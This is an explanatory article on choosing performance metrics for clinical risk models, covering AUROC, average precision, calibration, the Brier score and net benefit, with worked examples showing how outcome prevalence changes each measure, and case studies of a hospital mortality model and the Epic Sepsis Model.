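# Choosing evaluation metrics for clinical risk models: AUROC, Brier score and precision-recall when outcome prevalence varies

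## What the measures calculate and how prevalence enters each one

A clinical risk model estimates each patient's probability of having or developing an outcome such as sepsis, cancer or death. Models range from short equations that a doctor could work through on paper to neural networks that use most of a hospital record. Once a model is finished, its developers or others should test it on patients from another place, time or setting, which is called external validation. Testers must choose from dozens of performance measures.

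Prevalence, the share of patients in a data set who have or develop the outcome, makes it hard to choose a metric because it can vary widely, for example from 2% at one hospital to 20% at another. (For new cases over a period, the strict term is incidence, but the arithmetic is the same.) Some measures change with prevalence even if the model handles each kind of patient exactly as before. A worse score at a new hospital may therefore mean that the model works worse there, or only that fewer of the patients are ill.

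Clinical studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) more often than any other measure, as Ventura and colleagues noted in 2026. People who compare hospitals like it because, under an assumption about the patients, it does not depend on prevalence. But AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks people, so it does not measure whether 10% of people with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome, or whether acting on the prediction would do any good.

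Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, sort performance measures into five families: discrimination (whether the model ranks patients with the outcome above patients without it), calibration (whether predicted risks match observed frequencies), overall performance (which combines discrimination and calibration), classification at a chosen cut-off, and clinical utility (whether the classifications lead to better decisions).

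### From a risk to a decision

To act on a predicted risk, a doctor needs a decision threshold, the risk at or above which a patient gets treatment or further investigation. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each patient who needed one. Van Calster and colleagues insist that the threshold be chosen on clinical grounds, and they advise against using the cut-off that maximises a statistic in the data, such as sensitivity plus specificity. Maximising that sum treats the two as equally important, which they almost never are, and implicitly sets the threshold at the prevalence. The same patient could then get a biopsy in one hospital but not in another because prevalence differs between them.

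With a threshold in place, every patient falls into one of four cells.

| | Has the outcome | Does not have the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (risk at or above the threshold) | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Not flagged | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Three proportions come straight from the table.

Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

Positive predictive value (PPV) = TP / (TP + FP)

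Sensitivity, called recall in machine learning, is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag. PPV, called precision in machine learning, is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. A clinician who sees an alert would want the PPV, because nobody yet knows whether the patient has the outcome.

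The denominators decide how prevalence comes in. Sensitivity uses only the left-hand column and specificity only the right-hand one, so making either column longer, with the same mix of patients in it, changes neither. PPV runs across a row and takes patients from both columns. Write prev for prevalence, sens for sensitivity and spec for specificity. Out of all patients, a share sens × prev are true positives and a share (1 − spec) × (1 − prev) are false positives, which gives

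PPV = (sens × prev) / (sens × prev + (1 − spec) × (1 − prev))

Positive predictive value (PPV) rises with prevalence when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Among 1,000 patients at 2% prevalence, a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 16 of the 20 patients with the outcome and 98 of the 980 without it. Its PPV is 16/114, or 14%, so about six in seven alerts are false. At 20% prevalence, the same model flags 160 of the 200 patients with the outcome and 80 of the 800 without it. Its PPV is then 67%, and one in three alerts is false.

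The same calculation is quicker with odds. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that the odds of disease after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For a positive result, this ratio is sensitivity divided by one minus specificity, which here is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. Odds of 1 to 49 (2% prevalence) therefore become 8 to 49, and odds of 1 to 4 (20%) become 8 to 4.

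### Five patients, ranked

Sensitivity, specificity and PPV are each calculated at a single threshold. AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarize a model's performance across all possible thresholds. An example with five patients is enough to show how.

| Predicted risk | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | No | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
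| 0.3 | No | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | No | 0.01 |

Two of the five patients have the outcome, so prevalence is 40%. Counting each patient without the outcome twice gives eight patients, two of them with the outcome, and prevalence falls to 25%. The model and the kinds of patient in the data set are unchanged.

Putting the threshold at each of the five risks in turn gives these figures.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | 1 − specificity | PPV at 40% prevalence | PPV at 25% prevalence |
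|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| 0.7 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/4 | 2/6 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 | 2/8 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity. It comes from signal detection, and *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020), a paper on learning theory, traces it to the analysis of radar systems in the 1940s. For the five patients, the curve has a height of 1/2 over the first third of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest, so the area under it is 1/6 + 2/3 = 0.833.

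There is a way to get that number without drawing anything. AUROC is the chance that a random patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + half the tied pairs) / (patients with the outcome × patients without it)

Pairing each of the two patients with the outcome with each of the three without gives six pairs. The patient at 0.9 outranks all three patients without the outcome. The patient at 0.6 outranks those at 0.3 and 0.1 but not the one at 0.7. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, which is 0.833 again. After the doubling, every pair occurs twice, so ten of twelve are in the right order and AUROC is unchanged. A model that ranks at random scores 0.5 at any prevalence, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

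Precision and recall come from information retrieval, where somebody searches a large collection and wants to know how many of the documents returned are relevant and how many of the relevant ones came back. Nobody there cares much about the millions of irrelevant documents that the search rightly left out, and true negatives accordingly appear in neither measure. The precision-recall curve plots PPV against sensitivity over all thresholds. Researchers usually compute the area under it as average precision:

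Average precision = Σ (recall at this threshold − recall at the next higher threshold) × precision at this threshold

Recall rises only when the threshold passes a patient who has the outcome, so average precision is calculated by averaging the precision at each such patient. In the five-patient example, precision is 1 at the patient with risk 0.9 and 2/3 at the patient with risk 0.6. The average is 0.833, which equals the AUROC only by coincidence. Counting each patient without the outcome twice puts two false positives above the patient at 0.6 instead of one, so precision there drops to 2/4 and average precision drops to 0.75.

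Average precision falls because the lower prevalence reduces PPV at every threshold that admits false positives. Precision does not change above a score of 0.9 in this ranking, because no patient without the outcome scores that high and there are no false positives to double. The size of the drop therefore depends on where the false positives sit in the ranking, so no single correction factor can convert a value from one hospital to another. The baseline also changes, because a random ranking has an AUPRC of about the prevalence. An AUPRC of 0.30 would be close to useless where a quarter of patients have the outcome and impressive where one in a hundred does.

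### Whether the probabilities are right

Dividing every predicted risk by 100 changes neither AUROC nor average precision, because the patients are still ranked in the same order. But the patient whose predicted risk was 90% would now have a predicted risk of 0.9%, which is too low for a doctor to act on.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In symbols, a model is calibrated if

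P(outcome | predicted risk = p) = p, for every p that it gives out

so that of 100 patients given a 10% risk, about 10 have the outcome. Statisticians distinguish stricter and looser versions of this. The simplest check compares totals: the number of patients with the outcome divided by the number expected, which is the sum of the predicted risks. A ratio below 1 means that the model overestimates risk on average.

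A model can rank patients well and still misestimate their risk. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a test of two models for ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million British patients. The models discriminated almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for the NICE version of the Framingham model. But Framingham overestimated risk. At the then customary threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

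A change in prevalence can produce such overestimation even if the model stays the same. If a calibrated model gives 100 patients a 10% risk and ten have the outcome, counting the other 90 twice lowers the prevalence to 10 in 190, about 5%, while the predicted risk remains 10%. In the five-patient data set, the predicted risks are too high even before the patients without the outcome are doubled, with 2.6 outcomes expected and 2 observed (an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.77). Doubling those patients raises the expected number to 3.7 and lowers the ratio to 0.54. Five patients are far too few to judge calibration, but adding only patients without the outcome lowers the ratio in larger data sets too. The usual remedy is recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities to the new population without changing the order of patients, so AUROC stays the same.

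The Brier score takes in ranking and calibration at once. With p for a patient's predicted risk, y for the outcome (1 if the patient has it, 0 if not) and N for the number of patients,

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better and 0 is perfect. The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was worried about forecasters at the US Weather Bureau who might announce something other than what they believed because it earned better marks, a practice known as hedging or "playing the system". The squared error removes the temptation. If the true chance of rain is p and the forecaster announces q, the expected score works out as

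p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and the forecaster can do nothing about the first term. The second is smallest when q equals p. With a true chance of 30%, honesty costs 0.21 on average and a confident "no rain" costs 0.30. A measure with this property, that no wrong set of probabilities can be expected to do better than the true ones, is called proper. AUROC is proper too, but in a weaker sense: a wrong set of probabilities cannot beat the true ones, yet it can tie with them, as the division by 100 does.

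Brier illustrated the score with ten real forecasts. It rained on three of those occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. Brier's original scale runs from 0 to 2 because he added the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together. The modern form counts only one of the two, which halves the scores to 0.095 and 0.21.

For the five patients the squared errors add up to 0.76, and the Brier score is 0.76 / 5 = 0.152. After the doubling it is 1.35 / 8 = 0.169. To see why it moves, split the errors by outcome. Among the two patients who have the outcome the mean squared error is 0.085; among the three who do not it is 0.197, mostly because of the unlucky patient at 0.7. The Brier score is the average of these two numbers weighted by group size:

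Brier score = prev × (mean squared error with the outcome) + (1 − prev) × (mean squared error without it)

When prevalence falls from 40% to 25%, the error within each group stays the same, but the group in which the model does worse gets more weight. Prati and Johari (2026) prove the general rule in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that a measure built from the prevalence and these two errors is unaffected by prevalence exactly when it depends only on the errors.

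A lower prevalence can therefore improve or worsen the Brier score. It improves the score when the model makes larger errors on patients with the outcome than on those without it. This is common with rare outcomes, where models give nearly everyone a low risk. A model that assigns every patient a risk equal to the prevalence has a Brier score of prev × (1 − prev), which is 0.25 at 50% prevalence and 0.0099 at 1%. The score at 1% looks excellent, even though the model cannot distinguish between patients at all.

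The scaled Brier score puts that empty model in the denominator:

Scaled Brier score = 1 − Brier score / (prev × (1 − prev))

A scaled Brier score of 0 means the model does no better than giving everyone the prevalence, and 1 is perfect. Brier's ten weather forecasts score 0.55. The scaled score still depends on prevalence. For the five patients the empty model scores 0.24, so the scaled Brier score is 1 − 0.152 / 0.24 = 0.37. At 25% prevalence the empty model scores 0.1875 and the scaled score is 1 − 0.169 / 0.1875 = 0.10. The empty model's lower score accounts for more than half of this drop, since the scaled score would have fallen to 0.19 even if the Brier score had stayed at 0.152. The rest comes from the rise in the Brier score itself. The model ranks the patients exactly as well as before, but its probabilities, which were already too high, are much too high at the lower prevalence.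 A reader who saw only 0.37 at one hospital and 0.10 at the other would conclude that the model had almost stopped working, which is right about its probabilities but wrong about its ranking.

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) object that weighting by prevalence can also favour the wrong test, because a disease's prevalence does not determine how much harm a missed case does (*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*).

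### Counting benefit and harm

Net benefit brings in the harm. It starts from the decision threshold, t. A doctor who treats at a risk of exactly t, and is indifferent at that point, holds that t × (benefit of treating a patient who has the outcome) equals (1 − t) × (harm of treating one who does not). The harm of a false positive is therefore t / (1 − t) times the benefit of a true positive, and with N patients in all

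Net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, each false positive has a weight of 1/9. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, give a hypothetical example of 100 men with a raised level of prostate specific antigen, a blood marker, of whom 25 have high-grade prostate cancer. Biopsying all of them finds the 25 cancers but involves 75 unnecessary biopsies. A new marker would send 72 men to biopsy and find 22 cancers, missing three cancers but avoiding 25 unnecessary biopsies. For a urologist who would do at most ten biopsies to find one cancer, biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 25% − 75% / 9 = 16.7%, slightly higher than the marker's 22% − 50% / 9 = 16.4%. Net benefit is measured in true positives, so 16.4% is equivalent to finding 164 cancers per 1,000 men with no unnecessary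 biopsies.

For a more reluctant urologist, with a threshold of 20%, the weight rises to 1/4 and the marker has the higher net benefit, at 9.5% compared with 6.25%. Because reasonable doctors choose different thresholds, researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of them. This plot, called a decision curve, also shows lines for treating everybody and treating nobody. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero by definition.

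Prevalence enters twice, through the true positives that are there to find and the false positives that are there to make:

Net benefit = sens × prev − (1 − spec) × (1 − prev) × t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, the model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a net benefit of 0.151 at 20% prevalence and 0.005 at 2%. Part of this drop occurs because net benefit cannot exceed the prevalence. Dividing by the prevalence gives the standardised net benefit, whose maximum is always 1. The model still falls from 0.76 to 0.26 on this measure, because at 2% prevalence the penalty for false positives cancels most of the benefit from true positives. Van Calster and colleagues report that decision scientists dislike the division because they think a measure of usefulness should reflect that a hospital with few cases has less to gain from a model.

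At a threshold of 50%, the model flags three of the five patients, two with the outcome and one without, so net benefit is 2/5 − 1/5 = 0.20. At the lower prevalence, net benefit is 2/8 − 2/8 = 0, so using the model is no better for the hospital than treating nobody.

| Measure | 40% prevalence | 25% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Average precision | 0.833 | 0.75 |
| Observed / expected outcomes | 0.77 | 0.54 |
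| Brier score | 0.152 | 0.169 |
| Scaled Brier score | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Net benefit at a 50% threshold | 0.20 | 0 |

### Why AUROC is the usual choice across sites, and what it assumes

The argument for AUROC is the top row of that table. Each comparison takes one patient with the outcome and one without, so the sizes of the two groups do not affect the result. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives a formula for AUROC that has no prevalence term and depends only on the distributions of scores among patients with and without the outcome. For each patient without the outcome, the formula takes the share of patients with the outcome who score lower. It then averages those shares and subtracts the average from 1. For the five patients, the shares are 1/2, 0 and 0, the average is 1/6, and the result is again 0.833. Richardson, Trevizani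 and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reached the same conclusion through simulation and a real case from biology.

If a model has an AUROC of 0.80 at a hospital where 20% of patients have the outcome and 0.70 at one where 2% do, prevalence alone cannot explain the difference. For any other measure in the table, a difference between the two hospitals could be due to prevalence alone.

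The argument that prevalence by itself does not change AUROC assumes that scores within each outcome group have the same distribution at every site. For a sepsis model, patients with sepsis must have the same distribution of scores at each hospital, and so must patients without it. Duplicating the records of patients without sepsis lowers prevalence and leaves both distributions unchanged. Differences in prevalence between real hospitals do not arise this way, so the assumption may not hold.

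An exchange in the journal *Machine Learning* addressed whether the assumption is reasonable. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned against relying on it where the predictors cause the outcome, or where an outcome group contains subgroups whose frequencies can change at different rates. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, accepted both points but replied that in many problems the outcome causes the predictors. For example, an infection causes fever, coughing and weakness. An epidemic increases the number of infected people, but unless the organism mutates, the same symptoms occur among them in the same proportions, so the make-up of the infected group stays constant, as AUROC requires.

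That defence works better for diagnosis than for prognosis. Suppose smokers have a 30% chance of developing a lung disease, everyone else has a 5% chance, and a model predicts exactly these risks. Half the patients at one clinic smoke, compared with one in ten at another.

| | Half smoke | One in ten smokes |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| PPV if the model flags smokers | 30% | 30% |
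| Sensitivity | 86% | 40% |
| Specificity | 58% | 92% |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The model is perfectly calibrated at both clinics and gives every patient the correct risk, yet AUROC differs between them. PPV, which is expected to change with prevalence, is the same at both. The clinics differ in case mix, the make-up of the patient group, and prevalence differs with it. At the clinic with few smokers, most of the people who fall ill are non-smokers, whom the model cannot distinguish from the healthy majority.

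Even where disease causes the symptoms, a different mix of subgroups can change the distribution of scores within an outcome class. Fawcett and Flach concede this with an example from telephone fraud. In medicine, the subgroups can be levels of severity. If one hospital admits mostly advanced cases and another mostly early ones, the scores among patients with the disease will differ, whatever the prevalence. Textbooks tend to pass over this problem. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* tells its readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable" for practical purposes, and according to *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, Ledley and Lusted, pioneers of formal reasoning in diagnosis, took them to depend on the disease and not on the population.

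The assumption often fails in real hospitals, making both the PPV formula and AUROC unreliable. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor who wants a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have one. One report compared patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from the orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. At 10% prevalence, the formula gives a PPV of 78% with these figures. A report on the same test in the general population found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which give a PPV of 50% at the same prevalence.

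## A hospital mortality model and a simulation in which only prevalence changes

In a simulation, a researcher can change prevalence alone by fixing the distribution of scores in each outcome group and changing only the groups' relative sizes. Two real hospitals always differ in other ways too. Edieal Pinker of Yale University used such a simulation in 2018 to criticise a model that was getting a lot of press.

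In *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on entire patient records from two American medical centres, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and the University of Chicago. The data covered 216,221 hospital stays of at least 24 hours, 2.3% of which ended in death. A day after admission, the networks predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.95 at UCSF and 0.93 at Chicago. A conventional score with 28 factors reached 0.85 at UCSF and 0.86 at Chicago.

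A technology news site reported the result as 0.95 "out of a perfect score of 1.0". Pinker (2018), in *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers*, thought the public would take this to mean that a flagged patient has a 95% chance of dying. Pinker wrote that the paper on the model did not report that chance, which is the PPV, and that it could be much lower than 95% because deaths were so rare.

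The paper did report PPV in another form, as Rajkomar, Dai and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Reply*. It gave the number needed to evaluate (1/PPV), which is how many flagged patients a team must examine to find one who will die. At a threshold that catches 80% of deaths, this was 7.4 at UCSF and 8.0 at Chicago, compared with 14.3 and 15.4 for the conventional score. The corresponding PPVs are about 13% for the model and 7% for the conventional score. *Reply* also corrected Pinker's reading of the 2.3%, which is the share of patients who died at any time during the stay rather than within 24 hours.

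Pinker was still right about the size of the PPV. In the UCSF test set, 170 of 9,624 patients died. Catching 136 of those deaths took about 1,000 alerts, of which about 870 were false. The false alerts involved only 9% of the survivors but made up more than six in seven of all alerts.

### The simulation

Pinker gave patients who die scores from a normal distribution with mean 30 and standard deviation 10, and survivors scores from one with mean 20 and the same standard deviation. The AUROC follows without any simulating. Take one random patient from each group and subtract the survivor's score from the other. The difference is also normal, with mean 30 − 20 = 10 and variance 10² + 10² = 200, so

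AUROC = P(difference > 0) = Φ(10 / √200) = Φ(0.707) = 0.76

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The sizes of the groups do not come into it.

Pinker ran the simulation 100 times at each of six prevalences, with 1,000 patients in each run. The last column below shows Pinker's AUPRC divided by the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Mean AUROC | Mean AUPRC | AUPRC / prevalence |
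|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.759 | 0.753 | 1.5 |
| 42.5% | 0.762 | 0.701 | 1.6 |
| 32.5% | 0.760 | 0.609 | 1.9 |
| 22.5% | 0.760 | 0.502 | 2.2 |
| 12.5% | 0.757 | 0.349 | 2.8 |
| 2.5% | 0.755 | 0.118 | 4.7 |

The small changes in AUROC are noise, since a run at 2.5% prevalence contains only about 25 deaths. AUPRC falls by more than four-fifths. Pinker concluded that AUROC alone cannot be enough for rare outcomes and recommended AUPRC as a "more realistic and less hype-able evaluation of accuracy".

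The first half of that claim is fair, but the simulation only weakly supports the second. By design, the model ranks patients equally well in every row. For example, a threshold of 30 always flags half of the patients who die and 16% of the survivors. With 500 deaths and 500 survivors, it produces 250 true alarms and 79 false ones, a PPV of 76%. With 25 deaths and 975 survivors, it produces 12 or 13 true alarms and 155 false ones, so the PPV falls to 7%, and AUPRC falls as well.

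The ratio in the last column could mislead in the opposite direction, because it triples even though the model has not improved. The maximum possible ratio, which a perfect model would score, rises from 2 at 50% prevalence to 40 at 2.5%.

### What a lower AUPRC at a second hospital can show

The second hospital's lower AUPRC does mean that a smaller share of its alerts will be true, averaged over all levels of sensitivity, and staff will have to respond to the false ones. But the hospital will run the model at one threshold, and the sensitivity and PPV at that threshold describe the workload more directly than an average that includes thresholds nobody would use.

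A lower AUPRC cannot show that the model ranks patients worse. Rajkomar and colleagues gave a good example in their reply to Pinker, where they added the AUPRC for all three of their yes-or-no outcomes. They had used the same method to train a separate model at each hospital. Prevalence here means prevalence in the test sets.

| Outcome | Hospital | Prevalence | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC / prevalence |
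|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | UCSF | 1.8% | 0.95 | 0.41 | 23 |
| | Chicago | 2.2% | 0.93 | 0.42 | 19 |
| Readmission within 30 days | UCSF | 10.5% | 0.77 | 0.28 | 2.7 |
| | Chicago | 15.1% | 0.76 | 0.37 | 2.4 |
| Stay of 7 days or more | UCSF | 22.3% | 0.86 | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| | Chicago | 24.2% | 0.85 | 0.66 | 2.7 |

The readmission model has a much higher AUPRC at Chicago, although its AUROC is the same at both hospitals. Pinker's simulated model has about the same AUROC, and interpolating in its table gives an AUPRC gap of about 0.09 between the two hospitals' prevalences. Rajkomar and colleagues found the same gap between the hospitals, so prevalence alone could account for all of it.

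The same trap awaits anyone who compares outcomes. By AUPRC, the models for long stays beat the models for death by a wide margin, although the models for death rank patients much better. Long stays are simply more than ten times as common. (Choosing between two models for one outcome in the same patients is a different matter, since prevalence is then the same for both.)

### Straight lines on a precision-recall curve

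A difference in AUPRC may come from the software rather than from prevalence, so the software is worth checking first. Average precision treats the curve as a series of steps, but some programs join the points with straight lines, which usually run through precisions that the model cannot reach. Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, trace the problem to the denominator of precision, the number of flagged patients, which changes from one point to the next. Averaging two precisions therefore does not give the precision of the averaged counts.

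Suppose that the model from the earlier PPV example, which flags 16 of 20 ill patients and 98 of 980 healthy ones, is a test that answers only yes or no. Its precision is 14%. Flagging everybody catches the last four at a precision of 2%. Average precision is then

0.8 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.116

A program that starts the curve at a recall of 0 and a precision of 1 and draws straight lines between points gives 0.47 for the same test. The midpoint of the first line corresponds to finding eight ill patients with about six false alarms. But all 114 flagged patients have the same score, so the test can't pick out those 14, and choosing flagged patients at random would give about 49 healthy patients for every eight ill ones.

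Errors of this size happen in practice. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, ran ten popular programs on one binary classifier of immune cells and got six different AUPRC values, from 0.416 to 0.684. Most of the programs agreed on AUROC. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the 13 teams finished first, tenth or last depending on the program and its settings.

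In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the function *average_precision_score* avoids straight lines for this reason. The library also offers a method that uses them, so readers can't tell which method an author used from the library's name alone. Chen and colleagues ask authors to state the program, its version and the method.

### Adjusting for prevalence

Dividing AUPRC by prevalence is the easiest adjustment, but the highest possible ratio is 1 divided by the prevalence, so the maximum also depends on prevalence. *COMBIO* (2026), a study of risk scores built from routine blood tests, reports ratios from 1.25 to 10.04 across six prediction tasks. In one task, 71% of the patients have liver disease, so even a perfect model could not exceed a ratio of about 1.4.

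The random baseline also changes when few patients are ill, because a random ranking then scores noticeably more than the prevalence. The excess is slight in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), which gives a random score of 0.512 for 100 ill patients among 200 and 0.011 for 100 among 10,000. It is large when only one patient among 100 is ill. A random ranking is equally likely to put that patient at any rank, so its expected score is the mean of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/100, which is 0.052, or about five times the prevalence.

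Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, start from the worst ranking instead, the one with every healthy patient above every ill one. Even this earns some area, because precision is above zero once the threshold reaches the ill patients:

Minimum AUPRC = 1 + (1 − prev) × ln(1 − prev) / prev

The minimum possible area under the precision-recall curve is 0.005 at 1% prevalence and 0.31 at 50%. Discarding healthy patients from a 1% sample until the groups are equal therefore raises the minimum by 0.3 without changing the model. Boyd and colleagues subtract the minimum from the area and divide by 1 minus the minimum, so that the worst ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1 at every prevalence. They say that this reduces the effect of prevalence but doesn't eliminate it. The reduction is very small for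 Pinker's model, whose rescaled area still drops from 0.64 to 0.11.

Recomputing each precision at a common reference prevalence works much better. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, give the false positives a weight w:

Precision at the reference = TP / (TP + w × FP), with w = prev × (1 − ref) / (ref × (1 − prev))

In Pinker's data at 2.5% prevalence, with a reference of 50%, w is 0.026. The 155 false alarms above a score of 30 then count as 4, and precision returns to 76%. Siblini and colleagues tried this on a million simulated cases while lowering prevalence from 50% to 0.1%, and the adjusted area stayed level. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, used the same relation to predict the curve for a test set with one positive case to ten negative ones from a balanced set, and the prediction closely matched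 the curve actually measured. (Siblini and colleagues call the adjusted measures "calibrated", but they have nothing to do with whether predicted risks are right.)

The reference prevalence has to be realistic because it can change which model scores higher. Suppose that model X ranks half of the ill patients above everyone else and the other half below 50% of the healthy patients, while model Y ranks 5% of the healthy patients first, then all the ill patients, then the remaining healthy patients. At a reference prevalence of 50%, Y has the larger area under the precision-recall curve, 0.85 compared with 0.80 for X. At 1%, X has the larger area, 0.51 compared with 0.09, because the healthy patients at the top of Y's list outnumber the ill patients about five to one. Siblini and colleagues suggest using the average prevalence of the groups being compared or, for a model not yet in use, the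 lowest prevalence likely in practice.

Flach and Kull redraw the axes. Their precision gain and recall gain are 0 when precision or recall equals the prevalence and 1 when it is perfect:

Precision gain = (precision − prev) / ((1 − prev) × precision)

Recall gain = (recall − prev) / ((1 − prev) × recall)

On these axes, points can be joined by straight lines, which solves the interpolation problem, but the curve still changes with prevalence. Williams shows that precision gain equals 1 − (1 − specificity) / sensitivity, which does not include prevalence, but recall gain does depend on it. At Pinker's threshold of 30, precision gain is 0.68 at every prevalence, while recall gain is 0 at 50% prevalence and 0.97 at 2.5%. At 2.5% prevalence, the left half of the curve covers recalls from 2.5% to 4.9%. With 25 deaths in a run, identifying one death gives a recall of 4%, so half of the area depends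 on where the model ranks a single patient.

If the top-scoring patient in such a run is one of those who die, the curve has no proper starting point. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) found this flaw. Their *meval*, a set of software tools for comparing patient groups in medical imaging, adds a version of the area under the curve that leaves out the undefined part.

The table below shows the measures for Pinker's model. The last two rows come directly from the normal distributions, not the simulated runs.

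| Measure | 50% prevalence | 2.5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| AUPRC | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| AUPRC / prevalence | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| AUPRC rescaled from worst to best ranking | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| AUPRC at a reference prevalence of 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Area under the precision-recall-gain curve | 0.53 | 0.89 |

Only AUROC and the AUPRC calculated at a fixed reference prevalence stay the same when prevalence changes. For both, this requires that the distribution of scores within each outcome group does not change.

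### Practice in 2026

Researchers have not settled on one of these. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer*, report AUROC together with average precision divided by prevalence. Their model's ratio is 6.1 for myelodysplastic syndromes, a rare group of bone marrow disorders (AUROC 0.71), and 1.5 for bacterial infections (AUROC 0.66). They report the largest relative gains for rare diagnoses. Some of that pattern is arithmetic, as Pinker's table shows, and some may be luck. For a diagnosis with five cases in their test set of 1,579 records, the average precision of a random ranking would be, on average, 2.4 times the prevalence.

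The organisers of a contest to detect early neoplasia (cancerous or precancerous tissue) in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet, scored the entries directly at a realistic prevalence. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) reports results for the full test set and for repeated samples in which neoplasia was as rare as in practice. The best AUPRC was 0.822 on the full set and 0.532 in the samples, achieved by different teams. The best PPV at 90% sensitivity fell from 32% to 3.5%, or one true alarm in 29, which is the figure a clinic would need. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends reporting discrimination, calibration and the raw counts at the threshold in use.

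Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested four models on chest X-rays from collections where tuberculosis prevalence ranged from 5.5% to 51%. They kept AUPRC as a secondary measure because it depends on prevalence, and they reweighted the Brier score to stated prevalences. They also compared the same 200 tuberculosis images first with 800 images of healthy people and then with 800 of people who had other illnesses. AUROC was between 0.075 and 0.306 lower in the second comparison, depending on the model, and adjusting for prevalence cannot correct this drop because prevalence was 20% both times.

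## One sepsis model in four health systems

Hospitals that differ in prevalence usually differ in case mix too, so it is hard to tell which difference changed a model's score. The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-documented example. Researchers have tested its two versions at more than a dozen American hospitals, where AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.92.

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals run software that searches patients' records for warning signs. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, so it adds up weighted items from the record. Every 15 to 20 minutes it gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

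### Version 1

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan found an AUROC of 0.63 at their own hospital, where about 7% of patients had sepsis. Part of the gap came from a different definition of sepsis. The PPV was 12%, so doctors would have to examine eight flagged patients to find one case, as the university's Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation notes in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

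In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes Epic's reply that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital does before using the model. At that threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all patients and still missed two-thirds of those with sepsis.

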